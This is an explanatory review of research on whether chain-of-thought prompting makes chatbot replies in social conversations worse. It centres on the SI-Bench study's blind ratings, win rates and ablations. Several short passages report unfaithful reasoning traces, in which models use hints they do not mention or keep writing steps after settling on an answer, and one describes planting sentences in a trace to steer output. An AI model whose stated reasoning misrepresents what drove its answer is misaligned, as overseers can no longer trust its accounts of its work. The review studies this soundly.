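# Does chain-of-thought prompting make conversational replies worse?

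## What is being compared, and what "gap" means

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means instructing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write out reasoning steps before it answers. The technique dates from 2022 and often raises scores in mathematics by a lot. Researchers have since tried it on writing the next message in a social conversation, and several found that the replies got worse. A small, scattered literature examines how much worse they get and why.

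An invented example shows what they mean. Two people have been chatting for a few weeks, and one of them cancels dinner for the second time, writing "Work again, sorry. You must be sick of me." A model that answers straight away might reply, "Only of your boss. Thursday?" If the same model first writes an analysis, it might write that the other person feels guilty and wants reassurance, that the aim is to keep the connection alive, and that a good strategy is to validate the feeling and offer an alternative. It might then reply, "I understand that you feel guilty, but I value our connection. Let's find an alternative date." Nothing in the analysis is wrong, but most people would probably prefer the first reply.

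The reasoning trace is the text of the analysis. A CoT reply is one that follows a prompted trace, and a direct reply is one that a model writes without any instruction to reason first.

### How the trace gets into the reply

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; one token goes onto the end, and the process repeats. Write x for the prompt (the instructions plus the conversation up to now) and y for a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of that reply is a product:

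p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A direct reply is one draw from this distribution. With CoT the model first draws a trace z from p(z|x), and then draws the reply from p(y|x,z). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, sum over all the traces that a model might have written, which gives the overall distribution of replies after reasoning:

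P(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) · p(z|x)

They point out that this differs from the non-thinking p(y|x), but the formula doesn't imply that it is a better distribution. In a long calculation, the trace holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to get right in a single pass, so there is good reason to expect an improvement. It is less obvious how a trace would help with a joke about someone's boss.

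The reply depends on all of z, including its wording. In the invented case, the words "validate" and "alternative" are in the context before the reply begins, and they can make "I understand" and "alternative date" more likely.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a trace can affect an answer. The researchers asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein appears more than 99% of the time. Then they planted a sentence at the start of the trace with a reason to leave Einstein out. Across 50 questions of this kind, the share of lists with the expected item fell by between 56 and 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason given. However, the planted sentence was a flat order, and an ordinary trace is much less blunt. The experiment establishes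 that z can shape y, but not how much a normal trace affects a chat message.

In experiments that use prompting, the instruction to reason is part of x, so the two conditions differ in their prompts as well as in whether there is a trace. "Think step by step" adds little to the prompt, but a CoT prompt written for conversation may list emotions, goals and tactics to consider. If the replies then get worse, the cause could be the extra instructions rather than the reasoning.

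### Prompted and built-in reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique by putting a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of its arithmetic tests. The examples showed the steps as well as the answer, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. When the reasoning came after the answer instead, accuracy on maths word problems was about the same as with no reasoning. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Its procedure called the model twice, first to get the reasoning z from the question x, then to get the answer from x and z together.

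Models with built-in reasoning are trained to produce a reasoning trace without being asked, usually in a separate block before the reply. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the prominent published recipes, in which models write long traces and reinforcement learning rewards them mainly for a correct final answer, with no direct reward for the content of the trace. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, also mixes in non-reasoning data in later stages and adds a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained this way has therefore had at least some practice at turning a trace into a reply that people like. An ordinary chat model prompted to reason may have had none, so results about one kind of reasoning do not automatically apply to the other.

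Some models let the user turn thinking on or off. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained in both modes. A flag in the prompt turns thinking off, and the reply then follows an empty thinking block. The comparison is fairly clean because both modes use the same weights and almost the same prompts.

The newest commercial models make the comparison harder. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off. The models may skip thinking on a simple message, but developers cannot force them to, and can see at most a summary of the trace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra likewise has no "none" setting for reasoning effort. Outside researchers therefore cannot force a direct reply from these systems or read the raw built-in trace, so they have to test the question on older or more open models.

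### Picking an answer and writing a reply

Many tests of social ability in language models are multiple choice. In SocialIQA, for example, the model reads a description of an everyday situation and chooses which of several options fits it. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring method, in which the model generates some text and a program extracts the answer, typically a letter, a number or a short phrase. The program ignores the rest of the text, so its tone doesn't affect the score.

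The wording of a chat message matters because the other person reads the whole message, not an answer extracted from it. If a reasoning trace makes a model's prose stiffer, its replies may get much worse without lowering its SocialIQA score. The same trace could even help the model judge a situation correctly while making its reply worse, so gains on multiple-choice social tests are weak evidence about replies.

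### A loss, a gap and an unfaithful trace

The literature contains three claims that are easy to run together.

The simplest claim is that reasoning lowers the quality of replies. To test it, raters compare a direct reply and a chain-of-thought (CoT) reply to the same message without knowing which is which. Nobody has to read the reasoning trace. A common measure is the CoT win rate, the share of pairs in which raters prefer the CoT reply, where 50% means no overall preference.

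A different gap, the reasoning-answer gap, occurs when raters find the trace good but the reply that follows it poor. Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) call this a "thought-action gap" in *SI-Bench*, a test built on real chat conversations. Measuring it requires a process score for the trace and a separate score for the reply, but no direct reply to compare it with.

Reasoning can make a reply worse without a gap between the trace and the reply, and vice versa. If raters give marks out of ten, a trace might get 9, the reply after it 5, and the direct reply to the same message 4. There is a gap, but the reasoning helped. In another case, the trace might misread the message and get 2, while the CoT reply gets 3 and the direct reply gets 6. Here the reasoning did harm, but there is no gap, because a bad analysis led to a bad message. Marks for analysis and marks for messages also come from different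 marking schemes, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The two scores need a reference point, such as a person's scores on the same two scales.

In mathematics, the quality of the trace usually matches the quality of the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had ended in a correct answer and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. But there were exceptions on less formal questions even in 2022. When Kojima and colleagues tried their prompt on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, although many of the traces were logically correct or contained only understandable mistakes. In one type of failure, the model reached several acceptable options and failed to narrow them to one. This looks like both a loss of accuracy and a gap between trace and answer, although the test involved no conversation.

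A correct answer can also follow an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic school maths problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces from unrelated problems, never produced a valid trace but still got 82% of problems right within the training range, mostly the short ones. These models are tiny by current standards, and maths problems differ from chat, but the results make it less surprising that a good trace can be followed by a bad reply.

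The remaining claim is about unfaithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model used to reach its answer, though a faithful trace can still be incorrect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when a shortcut from the prompt to the answer bypasses the trace. There is plenty of evidence for such shortcuts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier tests that placed a hint in the prompt and found that models often based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine open-weight models and found that the most common mismatch was a model continuing to generate steps after it had internally settled on an answer.

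Whether a trace is faithful does not determine whether the reply is good. Faithfulness does matter for explaining a gap, however, because a good analysis can precede a bad reply for two opposite reasons. The reply may have hardly depended on the analysis. In that case p(y|x,z) barely changes with z, so the content of the trace cannot have spoiled the reply, and the more likely causes are the longer prompt or the model's ordinary weakness at writing messages. Alternatively, the reply may have followed the analysis too closely, as in the invented message that reads "I understand that you feel guilty" because the plan was to validate the feeling. Then the trace did influence the reply, and the fault lies in how the plan was put into words. The phrase "thought-action gap" rather suggests the first explanation, but a high score for the trace and a low score for the reply are consistent with both.

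### The general record of CoT

In early work, Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths word problems, from 10.4% to 40.7% by adding one sentence to the prompt. Wei and colleagues more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on the same set. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, they found that accuracy barely changed or fell.

By 2024 many people assumed that step-by-step reasoning helps with almost any problem that requires thought. Sprague and colleagues tested this by collecting 1,218 comparisons between CoT and direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. They did not count this difference as a success, given the extra computation. Their own experiments, with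 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. They suggest that CoT helps mainly with carrying out steps and keeping track of the results, which few questions outside mathematics and logic require.

Two of their results come closer to conversation. On SocialIQA, CoT made little or no difference. On BiGGen Bench, where a model writes free-form responses and another model grades them from 1 to 5, they had the model plan its response first and showed the grader only the response. Planning improved the scores slightly. BiGGen Bench includes mathematics and planning problems, so this result is weak evidence about tact, but it is evidence against the idea that planning before writing always makes responses worse. The results so far suggest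 that CoT would leave chat replies about as good as they were, so a clear loss would need a separate explanation.

The benefit has also shrunk as models have changed. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that a CoT prompt generally gave models without built-in reasoning a small average improvement and gave reasoning models marginal gains at best, while taking considerably more time and tokens. In models without built-in reasoning, it could also make answers more variable, with occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right. The report also found that many recent models reasoned in steps without being asked, so the prompt changed little. This complicates any comparison of prompts, since a supposedly direct reply may already involve some reasoning.

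## A blind comparison on real chat conversations

The central study of this question is SI-Bench, the benchmark in which Huang and colleagues named the thought-action gap. For real chat messages, its annotators compared direct replies with CoT replies without knowing which were which.

Huang and colleagues collected 2,221 Chinese conversations from a social networking app, each with several turns between two people. Most earlier benchmarks relied on simulated chats between two models. The researchers believe such chats miss how people really write to each other and how the relationship between them changes.

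The researchers wanted moments when it is hard to know what to write back. They defined 12 kinds, in four groups:

- Implied meaning: euphemism, irony or sarcasm, humour, and hints.
- Equivocation: ambiguous or vague messages, which people send when any straight answer would cost them something.
- Relational distance: a refusal, or "push-pull", in which someone who has been warm suddenly cools off, to test the other's interest or to regain control.
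- Relational tests: challenges to a person's worth (such as a question about income), to their authenticity (are those photos really you?) or to their commitment (how many other people are you chatting with?), and counter-tests, which turn the challenge back on the challenger.

Human annotation is expensive, so the scored comparison covers only 312 of the 2,221 conversations. It tested eight models in use in 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude-4-Opus, Qwen-2.5-Max, two Gemini 2.5 models and two of ByteDance's Doubao models. Each model wrote the next message for one of the two people in a conversation, once directly and once with CoT. Before writing the CoT reply, it filled in five points: the motivation behind the other person's last message, the cause of that motivation, the other person's emotional attitude, the social intention of the reply, and the speaker's communicative strategy. Both prompts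 limited the reply to 15 characters, about one short sentence in Chinese, so a CoT reply couldn't score better or worse by being longer.

Three annotators saw the replies in random order and scored each one 0, 5 or 10. If they gave both replies in a pair the same score, they had to choose the one they preferred. The CoT win rate is the share of pairs that the CoT reply won, either by a higher score or by this forced choice.

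Agreement between the annotators in SI-Bench was fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.712. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the amount of disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the amount expected by chance. It equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. By the usual rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support tentative conclusions. This overall figure also doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on the forced choices, which matter a lot.

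### What counts as a good reply

A reply scores 0 if it is stiff, overly formal or robotic, or makes no sense in context. It also scores 0 if it hurts the relationship by being offensive, preachy or judgmental, stalls the conversation by dodging the topic, or uses a strategy that doesn't fit what the speaker feels and wants. A reply scores 5 if it is fluent, conversational and safe, and shows some awareness of strategy, but is passive or defensive. The rubric describes such a reply as leaving the speaker in a weaker position, with less "social value and personal charm". To score 10, a reply must also take the initiative by steering the conversation, handling the difficulty tactfully and conveying charisma.

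This scoring favors messages that steer the conversation. If someone writes that they are tired and going to bed, "Sleep well, talk tomorrow" is a kind and natural reply, and many people would want nothing more. But it does little to steer the conversation, so it would probably get a 5, while a teasing line that sets up tomorrow's chat could get a 10. Both prompts also give the models the goal of influencing the conversation, guiding its direction and building a deep connection. The CoT prompt lists arranging a meeting and exchanging contact details as examples of a final aim.

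The researchers work for Hello Group, a Chinese company with a commercial interest in messages of this kind. According to its *OUR BRANDS* page, its apps include Momo, which connects people through location and interests, and the dating apps Tantan, happn and Coffee Meets Bagel. On its second-quarter earnings call, Hello Group (2025) said that Momo was testing an AI chat assistant that suggests content to male users during a conversation. The company credited the assistant with more multi-round conversations and better retention. Huang and colleagues don't name the app that their data came from, and nothing shows that they wrote the rubric with the assistant in mind. But the rubric gives a 10 to messages that keep a chat going and make the sender look attractive, and such an assistant needs to suggest messages like these. A counselling service or a group of old friends would probably have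 defined the top grade differently.

The annotators used one rubric for both kinds of reply, so its slant doesn't automatically favour either. But the slant could affect the comparison if reasoning changes how much initiative a model takes. A prompt that makes a model state an intention and a strategy may well produce more purposeful messages, which could gain points for initiative even if they sound less natural. CoT would then look better than it would under a rubric based mainly on ease or warmth.

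### Better analysis, weaker messages

All eight models have CoT win rates below 50%, from 31.2% to 48.6%. The annotators also scored the reasoning traces, again at 0, 5 or 10 for each of the five points, and here some models beat the human expert whom Huang and colleagues had recruited to do the same task. The results for the two Gemini models and the expert show the pattern:

| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Human expert |
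|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 8.04 | 5.66 | 5.68 |
| Cause | 8.01 | 6.49 | 5.41 |
| Emotional attitude | 9.06 | 7.93 | 6.99 |
| Social intention | 8.22 | 7.57 | 7.68 |
| Communicative strategy | 6.99 | 7.01 | 7.11 |
| Average of the five | 8.06 | 6.93 | 6.57 |
| CoT reply | 5.73 | 4.56 | 6.13 |
| Direct reply | 5.94 | 4.61 | 6.40 |
| CoT win rate | 37.6% | 33.2% | 43.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro scores about 1.5 points higher than the expert on the analysis but 0.4 points lower on the reply that follows it. This is the thought-action gap, measured against the expert's scores because the comparison needs a reference point.

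The models' lead over the expert in analysis is largest on the three criteria about the other person, where Gemini-2.5-Pro scores at least two points higher. On communicative strategy, the step closest to the message itself, the expert's 7.11 is slightly above the scores of both Gemini models and GPT-4o (7.06). So the models may be better than the expert mainly at explaining what someone else feels and why, and no better at deciding how to respond.

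The marking scheme for the trace may also favour models. An analysis that correctly names the other person's main emotion gets 5, but it has to capture complex or contradictory emotions to get 10. A "profound" explanation that connects several pieces of context also scores higher than a reasonable one. Language models produce elaborate commentary easily, whereas a person who has to write out five points for each of several hundred conversations may write only a few words about a situation they understand well. The process score measures the written analysis, which can be a poor measure of a person's understanding.

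None of the models matches the expert's direct replies, which average 6.40. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, averages 5.94 without prompted reasoning, 0.46 below the expert, and the CoT prompt lowers its score by another 0.21. GPT-4o's direct replies score 1.86 points below the expert's, and CoT narrows the gap. Prompted reasoning therefore can't be the main reason these models wrote worse messages than the expert.

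### Why the mean can rise while the win rate falls below half

With CoT, GPT-4o's average reply score rises from 4.54 to 5.07, Qwen-2.5-Max's rises from 4.47 to 4.85, and Claude-4-Opus's rises very slightly. Across all eight models, the average score falls by only about 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. Yet the win rates are all below 50%, some far below. Huang and colleagues write that CoT "consistently degrades the quality of final replies", which fits the win rates but not the means.

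It helps to see what the mean measures here. With only three possible scores,

mean = 5 + 5 × (share of 10s − share of 0s)

GPT-4o's direct replies had a mean score of 4.54, which means that replies graded 0 outnumbered replies graded 10 by about 9 in every 100. With CoT, the mean was 5.07, and 10s outnumbered 0s by about 1 in 100. For the expert's direct replies, 10s outnumbered 0s by 28 in 100. The mean changes only when a reply's grade changes, so it doesn't reflect preferences between replies with the same grade, which the win rate counts in full.

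An invented example shows how far apart the two can end up. Take 100 pairs of replies. In 24 the CoT reply scores 5 points higher than the direct reply, and in 16 it scores 5 points lower. The remaining 60 are ties, and when the annotators have to choose, they prefer the CoT reply in only 15 of them. The mean change is

(24 × 5 − 16 × 5) / 100 = +0.40

and the CoT win rate is

(24 + 15) / 100 = 39%

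Both figures are close to Qwen-2.5-Max's actual ones. When the grades differ, the CoT reply has the better grade more than half the time. It loses overall because the annotators chose the direct reply in three-quarters of the ties.

More generally, let a be the share of pairs in which CoT scores one grade higher, b the share in which it scores one grade lower, t the share of ties, and q the fraction of ties that go to CoT. Then the mean changes by 5(a − b), and the win rate is a + qt. If the annotators had split the ties evenly (q = ½), the win rate would be ½ + (a − b)/2. Each point of change in the mean would then move the win rate by ten percentage points. This gives a win rate to compare with the real one:

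| | Change in mean with CoT | Win rate if ties split evenly | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.53 | 55.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.05 | 49.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −0.21 | 47.9% | 37.6% |
| Human expert | −0.27 | 47.3% | 43.4% |

The actual win rate is lower in every row. This is clearest for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its two kinds of reply have almost the same mean, but the annotators preferred the direct one about twice as often.

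The formula assumes that grades differ by a single step. Such numbers could also arise if CoT replies won rarely but by a lot (10 against 0) and lost often but by a little, which would raise the mean more than the win rate. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a preference within the ties is the more likely explanation. If ties were split evenly, two-step wins would have to outnumber two-step losses by about 33 in every 100 pairs, which would be a very strange distribution. For GPT-4o, the required surplus is only about 13 in 100, so both explanations could contribute.

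The preference against CoT may therefore lie largely in differences too fine for a three-grade scale. Those differences could still be large, since a slightly stiff message and an insult can both get 0, and the passing grade of 5 covers everything from a dull reply to a pleasant one that just lacks initiative. But a forced choice also turns even a faint preference into a full win. If the direct reply were always slightly better, the CoT win rate would be 0%. The win rates show how often people preferred the direct reply but not by how much, so a figure like 33.2% is compatible with either a mild or a serious loss in quality.

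The means are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. In the invented example, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. With 312 such pairs, the 95% margin on the mean change would be about ±0.35. GPT-4o's rise would be clearly outside that margin and Qwen-2.5-Max's just outside it, while the falls for Gemini-2.5-Pro and the expert could easily be due to chance. The margin is only a rough guide because it depends on the invented share of ties, but it suggests that most of the changes in the mean are too small to be strong evidence of improvement or decline.

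### How certain the win rates are

If each of the 312 pairs gives one independent result, an approximate 95% interval for a win rate p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/312)

The interval for GPT-4o's 48.6% runs from 43% to 54%, so the result is compatible with no effect or even a small preference for the CoT replies. The intervals for the other seven models all exclude 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's runs from 32% to 43%, Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 28% to 38%, and that of the lowest result, 31.2%, from 26% to 36%. These seven results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which 312 conversations the researchers picked, provided that those conversations resemble the rest.

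The eight results are not independent, because the models answered the same messages under the same two prompts and the same three annotators judged them. If the annotators happened to share a taste for breezy messages, it would affect all eight results. We therefore can't treat the probability of all eight falling below 50% by chance as 1 in 256, which assumes independence. The intervals don't account for the choice of annotators either, only for the choice of conversations.

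Huang and colleagues don't say how they pooled the three annotators' preferences. Unless they left out some pairs, they probably counted every vote separately rather than taking the majority verdict on each pair. With majority verdicts on 312 pairs, 151 wins would be 48.4% and 152 would be 48.7%, so the published figure of 48.6% would be impossible. With three votes for each pair, 455 votes out of 936 is 48.6%. The published figures of 31.2%, 33.2%, 37.6% and 43.4% also fit a count out of 936 but not one out of 312.

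Pooling somewhat changes the size of the effect. If each annotator votes independently and prefers Gemini-2.5-Pro's CoT reply 37.6% of the time, majority verdicts would favor CoT in only about 32% of the pairs. Pooling matters less for the intervals. The three votes on each pair tend to agree, so 936 votes carry less information than 936 separate pairs would, though at least as much as 312. The intervals above are the cautious version, but GPT-4o's would still include 50% even if all 936 votes were independent.

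### Some of the direct replies may have followed reasoning

The comparison also depends on whether the models reasoned without being asked. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, thinking cannot be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusts when and how much it thinks unless the developer sets its thinking budget to zero. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) describes the thinking version of that model, which SI-Bench calls Doubao-1.6-Thinking, as trained to reason at length before it responds. The "direct" replies from these models may therefore have followed a reasoning trace that the annotators never saw.

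This is a common problem. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons between CoT and direct answers and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when asked for a direct answer. This can greatly change the measured gain from CoT. The most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with its built-in reasoning off, gained 2.7 points from CoT when the researchers only requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they forced one.

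SI-Bench prevents written reasoning in its direct condition better than most comparisons do. Its direct prompt allows only a single field containing the reply, so an ordinary chat model such as GPT-4o has nowhere to write an analysis. The format doesn't prevent hidden reasoning, however, so for Gemini-2.5-Pro the comparison is between built-in reasoning alone and built-in reasoning plus a written five-point analysis. Since both sides involve reasoning, the model's 37.6% win rate is more likely due to the prescribed analysis, or to the longer prompt that asks for it, than to reasoning as such. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning and so gives a cleaner contrast, and it is the only model whose result is compatible with no loss.

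### The expert's replies got worse too

The human expert wrote replies with and without the five-point analysis, and the annotators judged them in the same way. The expert's average score fell from 6.40 without the analysis to 6.13 with it. The CoT win rate was 43.4%, with an approximate interval of 38% to 49%, which narrowly excludes 50%.

If this holds up, the loss is not limited to language models. Huang and colleagues conclude that CoT can act as a "cognitive constraint" on replies that would otherwise come intuitively. The expert's result fits that conclusion, because a person who fills in a form about motives and strategies before sending a one-line message may well write a more laboured one. It also counts against explanations that depend entirely on how language models work, such as words from the trace becoming more probable in the reply, unless something similar happens in people.

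But the expert was a single graduate student. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one person may underestimate how well experts can do. It weakens the comparison between the expert's own two sets of replies even more, because 312 conversations with one student are very little evidence about people in general. Someone used to planning what they write might have improved with the analysis. The student also wrote both replies to each message, so the second was hardly a fresh attempt. If the direct reply came first and used the best idea, the CoT reply would have been at a disadvantage unrelated to reasoning. A stronger test would use many writers and have each one reply to a given message only once, either with or without the form.

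Gemini-2.5-Pro's mean score fell slightly less than the expert's (0.21 against 0.27), but its win rate was lower (37.6% against 43.4%). Whatever the annotators disliked about Gemini's CoT replies mostly affected their choices between replies with equal scores, and the expert's CoT replies seem to have had less of it.

### No replication so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison, an SI-Bench update with more annotated conversations, or SI-Bench results for any 2026 model. The evidence from blind human ratings of real chats is still one study, in Chinese, with three annotators. Nobody sent the replies, so it is unknown how the people in the conversations would have reacted.

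The closest tests on newer models turn built-in reasoning on and off rather than prompting for a five-point analysis. *PerSo* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen-3.5 with and without thinking in realistic persuasion scenarios. For the largest model, thinking raised accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.75% and slightly lowered accuracy on beliefs, from 80.5% to 79.0%. On the behavioural task, thinking improved the smallest model's results and worsened those of the two larger ones. As with Gemini-2.5-Pro's high marks for analysing the other person's feelings, the gain on emotions didn't reliably carry over to behaviour.

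*JaleesBench* (2026) tests whether AI assistants are good spiritual company. It is somewhat closer to a test of replies because it scores the counsel a model gives. The researchers reran 140 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, with thinking on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went from +0.23 to +0.20, GLM-5.1's from −0.18 to −0.17 and Gemma-4-31B's from −0.34 to −0.30. All three changes were well within the margin of error. Thinking did help Gemma solve a classic reasoning puzzle that it had failed with thinking off. The researchers conclude that the models had failed to recognise what kind of situation they were in, so more reasoning did not change their advice.

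## What the similarity scores, example cases and ablations say about the cause

To find the cause of the lower win rates, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the replies resemble the traces, examined pairs in which the CoT reply failed badly, and removed steps of the analysis one at a time. We want to know whether CoT replies ignore a good analysis or follow it too closely.

### Similarity between trace and reply

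An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions with no readable meaning, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number measures talk about feelings and the second measures talk about plans. In the invented exchange about a cancelled dinner, the analysis might be (4, 3), the reply that begins "I understand that you feel guilty" might be (3, 4), and "Only of your boss. Thursday?" might be (0, 5). Each vector has length 5, so

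trace and CoT reply: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96

trace and direct reply: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60

Huang and colleagues found that the reasoning traces were significantly more similar to the CoT replies than to the direct replies. They conclude that the reasoning influences the reply.

They are probably right, but the CoT prompt could by itself produce some of the similarity between the trace and the reply. The same instructions come before both, so a prompt that mentions consolation can make both consoling even if the reply ignores the trace. One could check this by having the model write a second trace for the same conversation. If the reply is closer to its own trace than to the second one, the difference must come from the trace.

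The trace's influence on the reply wouldn't by itself explain the loss of quality. "Don't feel guilty, feel hungry. New date?" borrows two words from the analysis of the cancelled dinner and is still a decent message. Echoed words raise the similarity scores of good and bad replies alike. Knowing whether the CoT replies closest to their traces also lose most often would be more informative, but the published analysis doesn't connect similarity with the annotators' ratings.

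The researchers also measured the traces to find out why some models outscored the human expert on analysis. The models' traces were longer than the expert's and had higher "content richness", a weighted score of vocabulary diversity and information entropy. Huang and colleagues think this helped the models' scores, which supports the suspicion that the marking scheme favours elaborate analyses. The part of the thought-action gap that comes from these high analysis scores has little to do with why the models' messages are worse.

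### The "shift the topic" case

Huang and colleagues picked out cases in which the trace and the direct reply both scored 10 and the CoT reply scored 0. The one they present is about a phone call. The strategy chosen in the trace is "shift the topic", and the CoT reply follows it by changing the subject. The direct reply turns the negotiation over the call into light companionship, which is better for the relationship and saves face.

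In an invented exchange that shows the difference, one person keeps pressing for a call and the other doesn't want one yet. The reply "Seen any good films lately?" changes the subject without answering the request. Saying "My voice has gone home, but I'm still here" turns down the call but shows that the speaker is willing to keep chatting.

Huang and colleagues draw two explanations from such cases. One is over-literal application, in which the model follows a named strategy word for word where a tactful speaker would adapt it. The other is loss of relational context, in which the model concentrates on details of its analysis and overlooks what the conversation shows about the two people's closeness, standing and face.

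Both explanations fit the phone call, but they predict different results in other cases. If over-literal application is the main cause, the damage should depend on the strategy. It should be greater for "shift the topic" and "end the conversation", which are risky when taken literally, than for "ask an open question", which is hard to carry out too literally. Replies should also improve if the analysis stops before naming a strategy. If loss of relational context is the main cause, the damage should depend on the situation. It should be worst when someone is testing the other person's commitment or has suddenly become distant, whatever strategy the model chooses, and removing the strategy should help little.

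Breaking down win rates by type of situation would be an easy first test of whether poor analysis explains the CoT losses. Huang and colleagues break down only the process scores this way. The models analysed explicit challenges best, such as tests of a person's worth or commitment, and did worst on euphemism, ambiguity, sarcasm and vagueness. If the CoT win rates were lowest for the explicit challenges, poor analysis could hardly be the reason.

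The phone call example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues say the direct reply applies the topic shift more naturally, but the model wrote that reply without choosing a strategy, and they inferred one from the finished message. It's just as possible that the model wrote a friendly line that happens to fit.

Some pairs will have a 10 for the direct reply and a 0 for the CoT reply even if CoT makes no difference on average, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If a quarter of direct replies scored 10 and a quarter of CoT replies scored 0, independently of each other, about 6% of pairs would meet this selection rule before anyone looked at the trace, or about 20 of the 312 conversations for each model. If CoT replies scored 10 and direct replies scored 0 at the same rates, about as many pairs would favour the CoT reply. Estimating how often CoT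 makes replies worse would require counting both kinds of pair.

These cases may not be typical of the loss either. Much of the preference against CoT seems to come from pairs in which both replies got the same score, whereas a fall from 10 to 0 is a much larger failure. Whatever went wrong in the phone call case may have little to do with why many other CoT replies were slightly less appealing.

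### Removing one step at a time

The ablation covers four models. For each one, Huang and colleagues removed one of the five points from the CoT prompt, kept the other four, and had the new replies scored with the same rubric. These are the mean reply scores:

| | Doubao-1.5-Pro | Doubao-1.6-Thinking | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 4.32 | 4.55 | 4.32 | 5.23 |
| Without motivation | 5.91 | 4.77 | 4.09 | 3.41 |
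| Without cause | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 3.18 |
| Without emotional attitude | 4.55 | 4.09 | 4.55 | 4.77 |
| Without social intention | 3.41 | 5.23 | 3.18 | 4.55 |
| Without communicative strategy | 3.41 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 3.64 |

Removing the communicative strategy step lowers the score in all four models, and the researchers conclude that this step gives the most direct guidance for a good reply. This seems to be evidence against over-literal application as the cause, since that explanation predicts better replies when the model no longer names a strategy. Removing the steps about the other person has mixed effects. Without the analysis of motivation, Doubao-1.5-Pro's score rises from 4.32 to 5.91, while Qwen-2.5-Max's falls from 5.23 to 3.41.

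Huang and colleagues write that they sampled 100 dialogues for each model, but that sample size can't produce means of 3.41 and 5.91 if one or three raters gave each reply a 0, 5 or 10. With one rater, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05. With three, it must be a multiple of 5/300, or about 0.0167, and the nearest possible values round to 3.40 and 3.42, and to 5.90 and 5.92.

With 22 dialogues and one score for each, the possible means are multiples of 5/22, or about 0.227. For example, 15 × 5/22 = 3.41 and 26 × 5/22 = 5.91. All but two of the 24 entries (4.60 and 4.02) fit this pattern. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a random figure with two decimals has only about a 4% chance of fitting. The reason for the mismatch is unknown. The researchers may have scored only a subset, or the description or the table may contain an error.

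If the number of dialogues really is 22, moving a single reply up or down one grade changes the mean by 0.23. Doubao-1.6-Thinking's score falls by that much without the strategy step, and GPT-4o's falls by barely more. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the rough estimate used above for the main comparison, the 95% margin would be about ±1.3. Only four of the 20 changes in the table are larger than that: Doubao-1.5-Pro's rise without motivation and three of Qwen-2.5-Max's falls. Even with 100 dialogues, the margin would be about ±0.6, still too wide for the falls in Doubao-1.6-Thinking and GPT-4o to be much evidence of an effect.

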